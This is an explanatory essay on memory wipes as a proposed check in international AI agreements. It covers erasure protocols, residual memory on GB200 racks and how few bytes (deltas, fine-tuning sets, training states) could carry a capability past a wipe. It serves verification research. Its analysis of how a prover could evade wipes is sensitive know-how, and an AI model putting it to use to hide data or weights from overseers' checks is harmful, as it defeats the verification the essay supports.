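# How Many Bytes Can Carry a Dangerous AI Capability Through a Memory Wipe

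## What is a memory wipe for, and what does it leave behind?

A memory wipe is a proposed check on what a data centre does with its AI hardware. A group of machines overwrites everything it holds, all at once, and an outside party confirms that nothing older remains. The machines then load an agreed set of AI models and go back to work. The proposal comes from AI verification, a young field that studies how one government or company could confirm that another is keeping to limits on AI. No agreement in force requires a memory wipe. *Memory Wipes*, an account of early trials on current AI hardware by the engineering firm Amodo Design, briefly mentions that a small amount of memory may be unwipeable. Whether that small amount is harmless depends on how many bytes it takes to carry an AI capability through the wipe.

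### An agreement between rivals

On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request (AI Frontiers, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, 2026). But states may refuse to hold back their own AI work if they cannot tell whether others are doing the same, because one-sided restraint could put them at a disadvantage (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025).

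Researchers call the party that operates the hardware the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI), assumes the hardest case, in which the two are rival states with the best cyberattack skills in the world, each acting together with all its domestic companies. The prover wants to break the rules without being detected, and the verifier may want to use the checks to steal the prover's models, code and data. A useful check therefore has to convince the verifier without giving it access to the prover's files. One attraction of a wipe is that it can show the verifier that the old contents are gone without revealing what they were.

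Memory wipes would support an agreement that permits inference, running a finished model to get answers, but forbids undeclared training, the much longer computation that produces a model. Inference may use only approved models, and the prover may load only these again after a wipe. Cankaya's sample treaty rules include such a whitelist, which a model might qualify for by passing a standard set of evaluations.

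Baker and colleagues distinguish two jobs in verifying such an agreement. The verifier has to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips are what the prover says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses. Wipes help with the second job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a different approach, compute accounting, in which the data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier tests the registry, and the data centre then argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. A wipe doesn't explain those remaining hours, but it removes what they produced.

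### Why a wipe ruins training and spares inference

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training and stay fixed during inference. While a machine works on a conversation, it keeps intermediate results, but it can delete these at the end or rebuild them from the text. The text takes up little space by data-centre standards, since a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, fit in two or three megabytes. An operator can therefore stop an inference machine, erase it, load the same weights and carry on after some downtime. Customers' files and past conversations have to last, but the operator can keep them in storage outside the wiped group and bring them back over links that the verifier monitors.

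At each training step, the machines run the model on a batch of data, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights a little. The next step starts from the adjusted weights, and a large run repeats this for weeks or months. Suppose a forbidden run would take 60 days on some group of machines, and their memory is wiped every 24 hours. If nothing survives the wipes, the machines start over every day and never get further than one day's training.

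*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that inference is naturally compartmentalized and that frontier training (the training of the most capable models) cannot be. Roughly, a compartmentalized workload splits into pieces that each need only a little input and a little computation. The argument doesn't cover small training jobs, which can finish between two wipes. A model trained this way works until the next wipe and then disappears, unless enough of it survives in some form.

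A wipe covers only the machines in its group, so it achieves little unless someone monitors what enters and leaves them. Amodo Design treats it as one tool alongside network taps, which record the traffic on a data centre's cables; recomputation, which reruns a sample of the declared work to check that the answers match; and protection against side channels, which are unintended routes for information. Together these would help a verifier establish what Amodo Design calls completeness, meaning that the declared work is all the work that was done.

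### Checking that a memory is empty

The verifier cannot rely on the prover or the prover's machines to confirm that data has been erased. Proof of secure erasure instead relies on memory having a fixed capacity, so if new data fill it, there is no room for old data.

The prover first writes prescribed data to every memory location. The data may be random numbers that the verifier sends, or numbers that the machine computes from a random key. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and sets a time limit on each answer. The limit allows enough time to read the right number from memory, but not to recompute it or fetch it from another device. The prescribed data has to be chosen carefully, because the prover could return a long run of zeros, for example, without storing any. All the machines in the group have to go through this at the same time, because data on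 a machine still waiting its turn would survive.

If the prover has left a fraction *f* of the memory without the prescribed data, each random question exposes this with probability *f*, so the prover passes *k* questions with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 1% held back, the chance of passing a thousand questions is about 1 in 23,000. With one millionth held back, a thousand questions would almost always miss it, and the verifier would need about 4.6 million questions for a 99% chance of catching it.

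After a wipe and a reload, a machine should hold the approved weights, the software that runs them, and whatever is in the residual memory, meaning the bytes that the wipe does not overwrite or cannot check. Residual memory is never zero because the erasure software itself occupies some memory, but Amodo Design expects to get the total below 1 GiB, or about a billion bytes.

### A proposal under test

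Few people work on memory wipes. Amodo Design is working on them and has tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and on server hardware with NVIDIA H200 chips. Cankaya includes wipes in a larger design as an optional supplement to network taps, describes the experiments so far as early-stage, and lists as one open question what evasion would be possible using memory that can't be erased. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040, also relies on wipes for verification. Its creators offer the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Some infrastructure exists for attacking such ideas before anyone depends on them. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a test bed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded red team (a group whose job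 is to defeat the defences) controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures.

Opinions differ on how soon this could be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, concludes that verifying rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed still needed years of research and development, although physical inspection could often substitute for the missing technology.

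AI Frontiers' commentary goes further and argues that a slowdown needs no new technology. It proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with access to the buildings and read-only access to logs, code and internal messages. They could also confirm that a particular data centre does only inference. This would be quicker than perfecting wipes, and the commentary may well be right that the barrier is political. But the scheme would let a rival see nearly everything. The commentary replies that states can already steal these secrets, which is plausible for today's companies but less obviously true of a state project with military-grade security. Wipes are for governments that would accept a check on their machines but not a foreign inspector in their code repository. Even wipes may require some inspection, since Cankaya's design assumes that somebody physically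 monitors the hardware.

### From parameters to bytes

Whether a remainder of a gigabyte is large or small depends on how much room a model takes. The size follows from two quantities, the number of parameters and the number of bits that each one occupies:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes 10¹² × 16 ÷ 8 = 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). At the same precision, a gigabyte holds half a billion parameters, or 1/2,000 of that model. Even so, a remainder under a gigabyte may threaten an agreement about trillion-parameter models.

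The calculation is incomplete because none of its numbers is fixed. A developer can store each weight in fewer bits, which is called quantization, and lose some accuracy. A model with far fewer parameters may also have the ability that worries the verifier. And the bytes that survive the wipe need not form a model by themselves.

Two facts about training explain this last point. First, developers usually go on to fine-tune a model after the main run ends, which means training it further on a smaller and more specialised body of data. This usually needs a small fraction of the original computation, and the new model closely resembles the old one. Second, the training algorithm, or optimizer, stores running statistics for every parameter, commonly an average of recent corrections and an average of their squares, and uses them to determine how far to move that parameter next. Because of these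 statistics, called the optimizer state, a training run in progress takes up several times as much memory as the weights alone.

### What could come through

A verifier accordingly has to think about three objects: a whole model, a delta on an approved model, and a training state.

A whole model is the complete set of weights. After the reload, it needs only hardware to run, so the list of approved models doesn't affect whether it can run. The formula above gives its size.

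A delta is the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model, and it is useless without the base. But if the base is an approved model, it is reloaded under the agreement after every wipe, so only the delta has to survive. The delta may be much smaller than the model if fine-tuning changed few weights, or changed many in a regular pattern that has a short description.

A training state is everything needed to resume a run as if nothing had interrupted it: the weights, the optimizer state and the position in the data. For a model of a given size, it is the largest of the three objects. A run that is one-tenth complete may have produced no dangerous ability, but its state preserves all the computation so far. A finished model has to survive only one wipe to be usable, at which point the violation has happened, whereas the state of a 60-day training run under daily wipes has to survive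 every one. The state becomes more valuable each time, and the verifier gets a new chance to find it every day.

A prover that loses some of the bytes may still recover the capability, because it might rebuild part of what is missing with more computation. The amount of computation this takes is the recovery compute. It is zero if everything survives, and if nothing survives the prover has to train from the beginning. A wipe that forces the prover to repeat most of the original computation achieves nearly all of its purpose, even if some useful bytes survive.

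### What counts as dangerous, and compared with what

"Dangerous capability" can mean two things here. One is useful help with serious harm. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers must test, before deploying a new model widely, how much it would increase access to weapons of mass destruction. The other is ability beyond a limit the parties have agreed, such as a ceiling on any model's performance at AI research, whether or not anyone has a particular misuse in mind. Help with one kind of harm is narrower than general ability and probably takes fewer bytes. Baker and colleagues caution that even a rule that a verifier can check perfectly, such as a maximum test score, may fail to track the risk it is supposed to limit, and a limit in bytes has the same problem.

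The number of bytes needed to carry a dangerous capability through a memory wipe depends on which model is reloaded afterward. If the only approved model is a small translation system, it can contribute little to a weapons project, and a prover who wanted a capable assistant after the wipe would have to preserve nearly all of that assistant. If the approved model is a large general-purpose one that already has the relevant knowledge, and its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests, the surviving bytes need only encode a change in behaviour. An agreement that caps ability at the level of the approved model falls between these cases. The surviving bytes would then have to carry the improvement over that level, which could be small or very large.

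How many bytes a wipe can safely leave behind therefore depends on which models the parties approve. Parties that want to run the strongest models everywhere will have to be stricter about what remains than parties that approve only weak ones.

Cankaya's sensible standard for verification in general is that evasion should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. Cankaya asks readers what scale of evasion would matter, but leaves the question open. For memory, the answer would be an unwipeable-memory budget, the largest amount of residual memory that an agreement accepts.

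## How much memory can today's wipes not reach?

A limit on residual memory is useful only if a real wipe can meet it, and there is little published evidence on whether one can. Most of it comes from Amodo Design's 2026 trials. The rest comes from computer security, where researchers developed proofs of secure erasure to clear malicious software from cheap connected devices. Amodo Design expects to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped, but according to a later commentary on the same work, over 100 TB would remain in a single rack. The figures differ by a factor of about 100,000 because they refer to different kinds of memory.

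### Reaching the physical memory

Amodo Design defines memory as anything that stores information, including the registers and caches inside a processor, main memory, disks, and the high-bandwidth memory on a GPU (the type of chip that does most AI computation). An ordinary program can reach only part of this. The operating system gives it virtual addresses, maps them onto physical memory, and moves some of the contents to disk when main memory runs short. So a program that requests and fills all the available memory could still leave parts of the physical chips untouched.

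Amodo Design therefore built its wiping program into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where the program can address physical memory directly and stop the system from moving data to disk. The program can crash the machine if it overwrites something the system needs. The engineers stripped the operating system down to what the wipe requires, and a full one would replace it afterwards. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compares seven erasure protocols on three microcontrollers. The tests erased only 2 to 8 kilobytes at a time because larger amounts also risked overwriting memory that the running program was using.

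### Numbers that take time to recompute

Amodo Design calculates that sending a rack's 500 TB of prescribed numbers over a 400-gigabit link would take the verifier two to three hours. The machine could instead compute the numbers from a key, which avoids the long transfer but weakens the check, because the prover can recompute a number rather than store it. If recomputing a number takes no longer than reading it, a correct answer doesn't show that the number was in memory.

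Amodo Design adopted a solution that Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, had developed for small devices. It uses a hash function H, which turns any input into a number of fixed length that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. It also uses a graph, meaning a set of points joined by one-way arrows that never lead back to where they started. Each point n receives a label, the hash of its own number together with the labels of the points whose arrows lead to it:

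L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

Computing a label with a long line of ancestors requires a long chain of hashes. Extra processors can't shorten the chain, because each hash needs the result of the one before. The prover works through the graph and stores one label in each memory location.

A prover that wanted to keep old data would have to discard some labels, and it could choose which. The graph therefore has to ensure that, whichever labels the prover discards, some take many hashes to recompute, a property known as depth-robustness. Suppose the memory should hold m labels and the prover keeps only M of them. In the graphs that Bursuc and colleagues construct, at least m − M of the required labels then lie at the end of a chain of at least γ missing hashes, so the prover has to redo at least γ hashes to answer a question about any one of these labels.

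Labels near the start of the graph are easy to recompute, so the prover doesn't store them. It calculates them on the way to the harder ones and then overwrites them. Amodo Design calls these temporary labels scaffolding. Bursuc and colleagues designed their graphs so that nearly all of this work fits inside the memory that the prover is filling. The workspace needed outside that memory is a small number of labels, whatever the size of the memory.

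### The time limit

The verifier has to choose γ so that the prover cannot recompute a label before its answer is due. Amodo Design writes this condition as q < γ, where q is the number of hashes the prover can perform within the time limit. The engineers measured 40.9 million hashes per second on the server's main processor and assumed a limit of 1 millisecond, which gives q = 40,900. Their construction requires γ to be a power of two, and the smallest one above q is 65,536.

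At the measured rate, 65,536 hashes take 1.6 milliseconds, so the margin over the 1-millisecond limit is a factor of 1.6. If the prover's processor computed this hash more than 60% faster, the verifier would have to double γ. But Amodo Design considers 1 millisecond a safe overestimate, since reading from memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and fast network switches add only microseconds. With a limit of 0.1 milliseconds, q would fall to 4,090 and the same graph would give a margin of 16.

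The engineers use the hash function BLAKE3 for GPU memory because it is fast on the GPU. For main memory, they use a function built from the AES encryption standard, which is fast on the main processor. This prevents either processor from helping to recompute the labels in the other's memory. They set γ to 32,768 for GPU memory.

Most of the labels the prover computes are scaffolding, which it does not keep. To fill 130 GiB of main memory with 32-byte labels, it has to store 4.4 billion of them. With a single graph it would have to compute 9.1 trillion, or 2,084 for every label it keeps, which would take 61 hours. These are corrected numbers, because Amodo Design's first published times left out part of this requirement and were too low.

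Splitting the memory into chunks, each with its own graph, saves time. A graph with 65,536 stored labels fills 2 MiB. The scaffolding per stored label grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the graph's size, so going from 4.4 billion labels to 65,536 cuts it to about a quarter. Processor threads can also work on different chunks at the same time. Smaller graphs need less workspace too, which leaves slightly less memory unwiped.

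### What the trials covered

On the Raspberry Pi, the program wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of main memory, along with the entire attached disk. That left roughly 100 MB of memory unwiped, or about 5%. The share would be much smaller on a server, because a minimal operating system doesn't grow in proportion to the memory it manages. But the Pi trial didn't include GPU drivers, and Amodo Design says it still has to work out how to keep their overhead small.

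Amodo Design measured how fast it could fill memory on its H200 server and scaled the results to the GB200, an NVIDIA system that combines main processors and GPUs. It estimates that filling the main memory and GPU memory of one GB200 compute tray, a single server unit in a rack, would take 2,565 seconds, or about 43 minutes. Each tray can compute its own labels, so a whole rack need not take much longer if the verifier can question all the trays at once.

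Disks are much slower. Amodo Design filled a 1 TB drive with an advertised writing speed of 4,000 MB per second. The drive kept up that speed for about 12 GiB, until its fast cache was full, then slowed to between 70 and 180 MiB per second. Filling it took about 1 hour 35 minutes. At that rate, the 15 TB of disk in a GB200 system would take about a day if the prover filled one drive at a time, hence the figure of over 24 hours. Writing to several drives at once should help, and Amodo Design plans to test this. Amodo Design also leaves open whether a data centre could keep all its storage outside the trays, so that a wipe would not have to include it.

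### One gibibyte or a hundred terabytes

Amodo Design expects a wipe to leave under 1 GiB of memory unerased, because a minimal Linux operating system stays in memory while the wipe runs. Its engineers think they can reach that target, and the closest measurement is the roughly 100 MB left on the Pi. Each compute tray would run its own copy of Linux, so if the figure applies per copy, a GB200 rack with 18 trays would keep under 18 GiB.

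The figure of over 100 TB refers to spare capacity in flash drives. These drives contain more storage than they advertise, and use the surplus to replace worn cells and keep up their writing speed. Ordinary software cannot address this surplus, so a verifier that distrusts the prover's hardware cannot assume it is empty, and a wipe that works through ordinary writes cannot show whether it is. Amodo Design published estimates of the memory in a GB200 system and how much of it a wipe cannot reach. The later commentary treats the unreachable amounts as per-device figures and multiplies them by the number of devices to get about 110 TB for a rack. That is more than a fifth of the 500 TB that Amodo Design uses as the size of a rack, so it may be too high.

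| Figure | What it refers to | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,900 MB of 2 GB | Main memory wiped on a Raspberry Pi | Measurement |
| 43 minutes | Main and GPU memory of one GB200 tray, without disks | Scaled from speeds on an H200 server |
| Over 24 hours | A GB200 system including 15 TB of disk | Scaled from one 1 TB drive |
| Under 1 GiB | Operating system and drivers that stay in memory | Expectation |
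| About 110 TB | Spare flash capacity in all the drives of a rack | A reader's inference from estimates |

Both residues apply to a wipe that includes the disks. If the disks stay outside the wiped group, the 110 TB no longer counts, the wipe takes about 43 minutes, and it misses on the order of a gibibyte per machine. The verifier must then rely on monitoring the links to those disks. For an agreement, whether the disks are inside the wiped group matters far more than any improvement to the wiping program.

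The wiping program also takes up space, though very little. Gil-Pons and colleagues measured the graph-based protocol at 1.2 to 1.6 kilobytes on their microcontrollers, plus 0.6 to 25 kilobytes for the hash function. Nearly all of the 100 MB on the Pi must therefore come from the operating system and the working space around the program.

Firmware, the permanent software that starts a device, also survives a wipe. NVIDIA (2025) lists 512 megabits (64 MB) of boot flash and 128 GB of main memory in the certificate of volatility for its Jetson Thor modules, which are small computers for robots and similar machines. A certificate of volatility records which memories keep their contents without power. A data-centre tray contains many more components, so its total firmware storage is probably larger. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo Design lists how to wipe them as an open question.

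### What random questions establish

If the prover has left a fraction f of the locations unfilled, a verifier asking n random questions will detect this with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For small f, a 95% chance of detection takes about 3/f questions. If a group of machines has 19,200 GiB of memory and disk and the prover holds back 1 GiB, f is 1/19,200 and the verifier needs about 57,500 questions. At one question per millisecond, this takes less than a minute.

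The verifier needs the right answers, so it must also compute labels, but only for the chunks it asks about. If each chunk is 2 MiB, the group contains 9.8 million chunks, and 57,500 questions cover about 0.6% of them. The verifier therefore does about 0.6% as much hashing as the prover, and it can do this in advance.

Cankaya tabulates the same formula for spot checks of declared computation. If 10,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.03% of the declarations are false, however much computation the prover declares. A limit in bytes is harder to check in a larger memory, because the same number of bytes is a smaller fraction of it. In the group of 19,200 GiB, 0.03% is about 6 GB. If the group were ten times as large, finding 1 GiB would take ten times as many questions.

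The state of a long training run has to survive every wipe, so a verifier can spread its questions over many wipes. A verifier that asked 960 questions at each of 60 daily wipes would have a 95% chance of catching a prover that held back 1 GiB every time. To have the same chance of catching a finished model, the verifier has to ask all 57,500 questions in a single wipe.

Accidental errors raise the number of questions further. If a compliant machine answered late or wrongly once in 100,000 questions, it would fail a 57,500-question test 44% of the time. Cankaya warns that a mismatch doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a flipped bit or faulty software, and that an agreement could collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation. A verifier that allowed up to three bad answers would need about 149,000 questions for the same 95% chance of catching 1 GiB.

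The formula applies only to locations that the prover is supposed to have filled. The test does not cover the operating system's memory, the firmware or the spare flash, and asking the prover more questions does not shrink these areas. To bound how much data could survive a wipe, the verifier has to add the size of these areas to the amount that the sampling could have missed.

The formula also goes further than what researchers have proved about the graph method. Bursuc and colleagues prove that a prover storing M of the m labels passes r rounds with probability at most about (M/m)^r, which is the sampling formula in another form. In their example, a device has 100 KB of memory, the verifier wants to detect 6 KB of malicious software, and the chance of passing falls below 1 in 1,000 after 112 rounds. But this bound applies only to provers that never guess, meaning that they hash only labels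 they have and send only answers they know to be right.

For provers without this restriction, the proof allows for some saving on every label. With Amodo Design's settings (256-bit labels, 65,536 of them to a graph, 40,900 hashes per answer), the saving is about 31 bits per label, or 12%. The general proof therefore gives no assurance against a prover that holds back less than about 12% of the memory, more than 2,000 times the fraction in the 1 GiB example. This allowance comes from the method of proof, and a real prover may not be able to achieve such a saving. Still, an agreement that depended on finding one part in 19,200 would rely on the no-guessing assumption.

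Streaming random numbers from the verifier avoids most of this problem. For that method, Bursuc and colleagues need no assumptions about hash functions, and the allowance is about one bit per stored block, or 0.4% for 256-bit blocks and 0.003% for 4 KiB blocks. Streaming takes two to three hours of network time per rack.

These proofs suited their original purpose better, because malicious software takes up a substantial part of a tiny device's memory. Gil-Pons and colleagues chose 71 rounds, enough to show with 99.9% confidence that a device had erased 90% of its memory. They judged that proving 99% would take hundreds of rounds, too many for slow devices communicating over Bluetooth. A data centre's network can handle tens of thousands of rounds, but the verifier there has to detect a far smaller fraction of unerased memory.

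### Help from other machines

A time limit also has to stop the prover from getting its answers elsewhere. Older erasure protocols assumed that the prover could communicate only with the verifier. Bursuc and colleagues make a weaker assumption. They allow a helper with unlimited memory and computing power to talk to the prover before the test and between questions, but assume it is too far away to respond to a question before the answer is due.

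The time limit determines how far away a helper must be to be ruled out. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a 1-millisecond limit rules out helpers more than about 100 km away, because the signal has to travel there and back. It doesn't rule out a machine in the next rack. Cankaya gives about 70 to 200 nanoseconds for a read from local memory and 1 to 2 microseconds for a read from another server over a fast data-centre network, both far below a millisecond.

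This is another reason to wipe all the machines at once, since any left out could answer for the others. The verifier must also ensure that nothing outside the group can reach the machines unobserved during the test. Amodo Design follows the same principle within one machine, where the program fills all the memory and disks before the verifier asks about any of them. The company also hopes to study partial or cumulative wipes, which would clear only part of a system at a time. These would interrupt the machines less but need some other assurance that data had not moved between the parts.

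A much shorter limit would let the verifier tell the machines apart. According to Cankaya, a remote read's delay is about ten times the timing noise on a well-tuned connection, but nobody has yet shown over a network connection that data is held in one server's memory rather than another's. A limit of 5 microseconds would also reduce q to about 200 hashes, which would allow much smaller graphs. Disks would need a longer limit, because even very fast ones take several microseconds to respond.

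Other prototypes measure time more closely, and most need a device near the memory they test. Cankaya describes several. Memory-printing fills a device's free main memory in a scattered order, which forces any hidden program to work from slower flash storage, and the delay reveals it. SAGE runs a checksum that occupies all of a GPU's processing units, and a protected part of the host computer times it. MULTIPASS uses a trusted microcontroller on a dedicated link to check whether data is on the chip or outside it. These tests could help a verifier confirm where data is, but they were not designed to clear a whole data centre.

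In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) consider a harder setting, in which neither the GPU nor its host can be trusted. One of their four tests times how fast a GPU hashes data, which depends on whether the data is in the GPU's own memory or has to come from outside. They present the timings as indications of how a GPU is being used and do not claim that they would hold up against a determined cheat. For a wipe between rival states, such a test could supplement the erasure protocol but not replace it.

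### A full memory can still compute

Even a perfect test shows only that the memory is full, and a full memory can still help a machine compute. Complexity theorists study this in a model called catalytic computing, in which a machine has a tiny free workspace and a large memory full of data. It may change the data while it works, as long as it restores everything exactly at the end. Theorists have proved that such a machine can solve problems that they believe are impossible with the tiny workspace alone.

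This does not let old data survive a wipe, but it means a machine with full memory is not necessarily idle. The results are theoretical and give no practical way to train a model. To show that nothing was running, a verifier using the test would still need further evidence, such as the machine's power use, or questions so frequent that the prover had no time to alter the labels and restore them.

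## What sets the smallest size of a capability?

A prover could carry a forbidden capability through a memory wipe by saving a copy of the weights, but there may be much shorter ways to keep a model. Information theory has an exact definition of the shortest one. By that definition, even a large model can be reduced to instructions for rebuilding it that fit in a text message. Wipes can still work, because following those instructions takes about as much computation as the original training.

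### The shortest description

The description length of a file, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs the file. A one-line program can print a million zeros, but a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than the full list. The choice of programming language makes little difference for a long file, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length.

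A conditional form of the definition lets the program read other data that is available anyway. Vitányi (2019), in *Logical depth for reversible Turing machines*, writes it as

K(x | y) = min { |p| : U(p, y) = x }

Here x is the file to rebuild, y is the available data, U is a universal computer, and |p| is the length of the program p in bits. If x is the second edition of a book and y is the first, a list of corrections is enough to rebuild x.

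For a memory wipe, y is everything the machines may load afterwards: the approved weights, the software, and whatever data the verifier lets in. The prover will have all of this after the wipe, so only p has to survive it.

### Rebuilding a model from its recipe

A training run is a program. It generates its starting weights from a short random seed, reads the training data in some order, and repeatedly applies the same update rule, so the code, seed and data together describe the finished weights. The code and seed are tiny next to a large model. The data may be large, but it doesn't have to survive the wipe if the agreement lets the machines read ordinary text afterwards.

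Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, estimated how short such a recipe can be. They wanted to measure how far researchers had tuned image classifiers to a popular test set. They imagined a referee who knew everything published before the test set existed and nothing published since, and wrote down what this referee would need to reproduce two well-known networks from the public training images. The recipes came to between 362 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they counted English text and whether the referee already knew an earlier network. The longest recipe, for ResNet-152, takes 129 bytes, compared with about 240 MB for the network's 60 million weights.

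The referee would choose new random starting weights and get a different network with about the same accuracy, which would be good enough for a prover too. No wipe can remove 129 bytes of instructions that an engineer could memorise, so description length alone gives a verifier no useful minimum.

But the referee would still have to train the network from the beginning. The physicist Charles Bennett introduced the term logical depth for roughly the time that a near-shortest program needs to produce its output. Vitányi's example is a book of difficult theorems in number theory. It has a very short description because all the theorems follow from a few definitions, but deriving them again would take a long time. A trained model is deep in the same sense, and a wipe mostly destroys the computation that the prover used to train it.

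### Fewest bytes for a given amount of computation

A program that stores a file verbatim and prints it is about as long as the file and finishes almost at once. The shortest program that produces the same file may run for an extremely long time. Other programs may fall between these two in length and speed. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), a survey of the field, describes this trade-off with time-bounded complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the file within t steps.

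A verifier needs a slightly different quantity, because the prover doesn't have to rebuild one particular file. Any model with the capability will do. Let C be the recovery compute that the prover spends after the wipe, and define

S(C) = the fewest surviving bytes from which the prover can obtain a model with the capability, using at most C computation and everything the agreement lets it reload

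The smallest size, S, depends on the compute available for recovery, C, and can only fall or stay level as C grows. With no recovery compute, S is the size of the smallest ready-to-run form of the model, or of the smallest delta if the base model is available. When C is enough for the prover to repeat the whole training run, S drops to zero. A claim that a capability fits in some number of bytes is therefore incomplete unless it includes the compute needed to unpack it.

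The time between wipes limits how much of the curve the prover can use. In the earlier example of a 60-day run under daily wipes, the same machines can't finish unpacking a description before the next wipe if unpacking takes more than a sixtieth of the original computation. Wiping twice as often would halve the compute available for recovery. A prover with ten times as many machines would have ten times as much, so the verifier has to account for the size of the whole site when setting the interval.

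### The information in a fine-tuning set

Fine-tuning can restore a capability with few surviving bytes and little compute. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to send someone a fine-tuned model without sending any weights. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of a base model and agree on a training algorithm. Both have the questions in the fine-tuning set, but only the sender has the answers.

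The sender encodes the first answer using the model's own predictions. If the model gives the answer a probability of 1/2, the code takes one bit, and if the probability is one in a thousand, it takes about ten. In general it takes −log₂ p bits. Both people then train their copies on the first example, which keeps the copies identical, and use the updated model to encode and decode the second answer. They continue through the whole set. The total cost is

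bits sent = Σ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(answer i | question i)

where pᵢ₋₁ is the prediction of the model after training on the first i − 1 examples. At the end the receiver has the fine-tuned model.

The prover is the sender before a wipe and the receiver after it. The approved model is the shared copy, and only the encoded answers have to survive, along with the questions if the prover has no other source for them. The method can be very compact. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) applies it to a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, starting from an untrained network. Without any model, the correct digits would take about 25 KB. The method encodes them in 4,100 bits, or 513 bytes, for a receiver that already has the images, and the resulting network reaches 99.5% accuracy on new images.

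A fine-tuning set for a language model might have 1,000 examples, each with a 300-token question and a 700-token answer, for a total of a million tokens. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of efficient fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, a language model usually needs around 1 bit to encode each token of text during the first pass of training. The whole set therefore takes about a million bits, or 125 KB. If the questions are available anyway, the answers alone take 87.5 KB. The weights of the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example take 2 TB, 16 million times as much as the whole set.

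Recovery also takes little compute. Thinking Machines notes that pretraining, the main training run, uses tens of trillions of tokens for today's leading models. If the base model learned from ten trillion, one pass over the fine-tuning set takes about a ten-millionth of the pretraining compute, and ten passes take a millionth. A gibibyte of residual memory has room for about 8,600 sets of this size. A verifier that accepts a gibibyte therefore can't assume it is too small to hold a fine-tuning change, and has to consider what fine-tuning could add to the approved model.

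Even 125 KB probably overstates what the model learns, since much of it records accidents of wording. To remove this part, Donoway and colleagues take the bits sent and subtract the bits the finished model would need for the same amount of new text from the same source. They call the result excess description length. If the model in the example averages 1.0 bit per token during the first pass and the finished model needs 0.9 bits per token on new text, the excess is 100,000 bits, or 12.5 KB. Random answers would still take many bits to send, but the excess would be about zero because nothing in them would help with new questions.

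*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the same subtraction for an entire training run and presents the result as a crude estimate. Neither version gives a minimum size. Donoway and colleagues prove that the excess depends on the training algorithm, so a better algorithm might teach the same thing with fewer bits.

The size of the change also depends on what the base model already knows. Donoway and colleagues point out that a single example can settle which of many rules applies, even if its answer is only yes or no. If a model considers a thousand rules equally likely and only one fits the example, the example removes about ten bits of uncertainty. Choosing among a million rules takes only about 20 bits. This works only if the right rule is already among those the model can apply.

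*Bits That Count* compares eliciting an ability the base model already has with teaching it a new one. In many cases, a few bits in a single example unlock a large part of an existing ability, while teaching takes orders of magnitude more information to reach similar performance. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that training on 29 worked examples from a reasoning model recovered substantial reasoning performance in a 32-billion-parameter model. The same training did little for the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and sometimes made them worse. The right byte limit therefore depends partly on the approved model's size.

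### The information in rewards

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt may run to thousands of tokens but produce only one score. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* contrasts this with pretraining, where each token can provide up to about 16 bits, the amount needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000.

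Thinking Machines shows why a score provides so little information with the usual policy-gradient methods. Each attempt changes the weights by a direction multiplied by a number. The direction depends on the model and its attempt, while the number is how far above or below average the attempt scored. Only the number depends on what the task rewards. If it can take B different values, it carries at most log₂ B bits about the task, or one bit for pass or fail, however large the model is.

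In one of Thinking Machines' runs, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, that gives about 320,000 bits, or 40 KB. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, made 5.3 million attempts, which gives about two-thirds of a megabyte.

These numbers seem too small to explain how much reinforcement learning improves models. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author labels speculative, suggests that the few bits have a large effect because all of them concern success at the task. Most of the bits in pretraining concern the wording of text. It adds that reinforcement learning works only when the base model is already close to the desired behaviour, and could not teach a language from nothing. This fits the results on elicitation. Thinking Machines warns that the limit of one bit per attempt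 may apply only to policy-gradient methods, and that other algorithms might learn more from each attempt.

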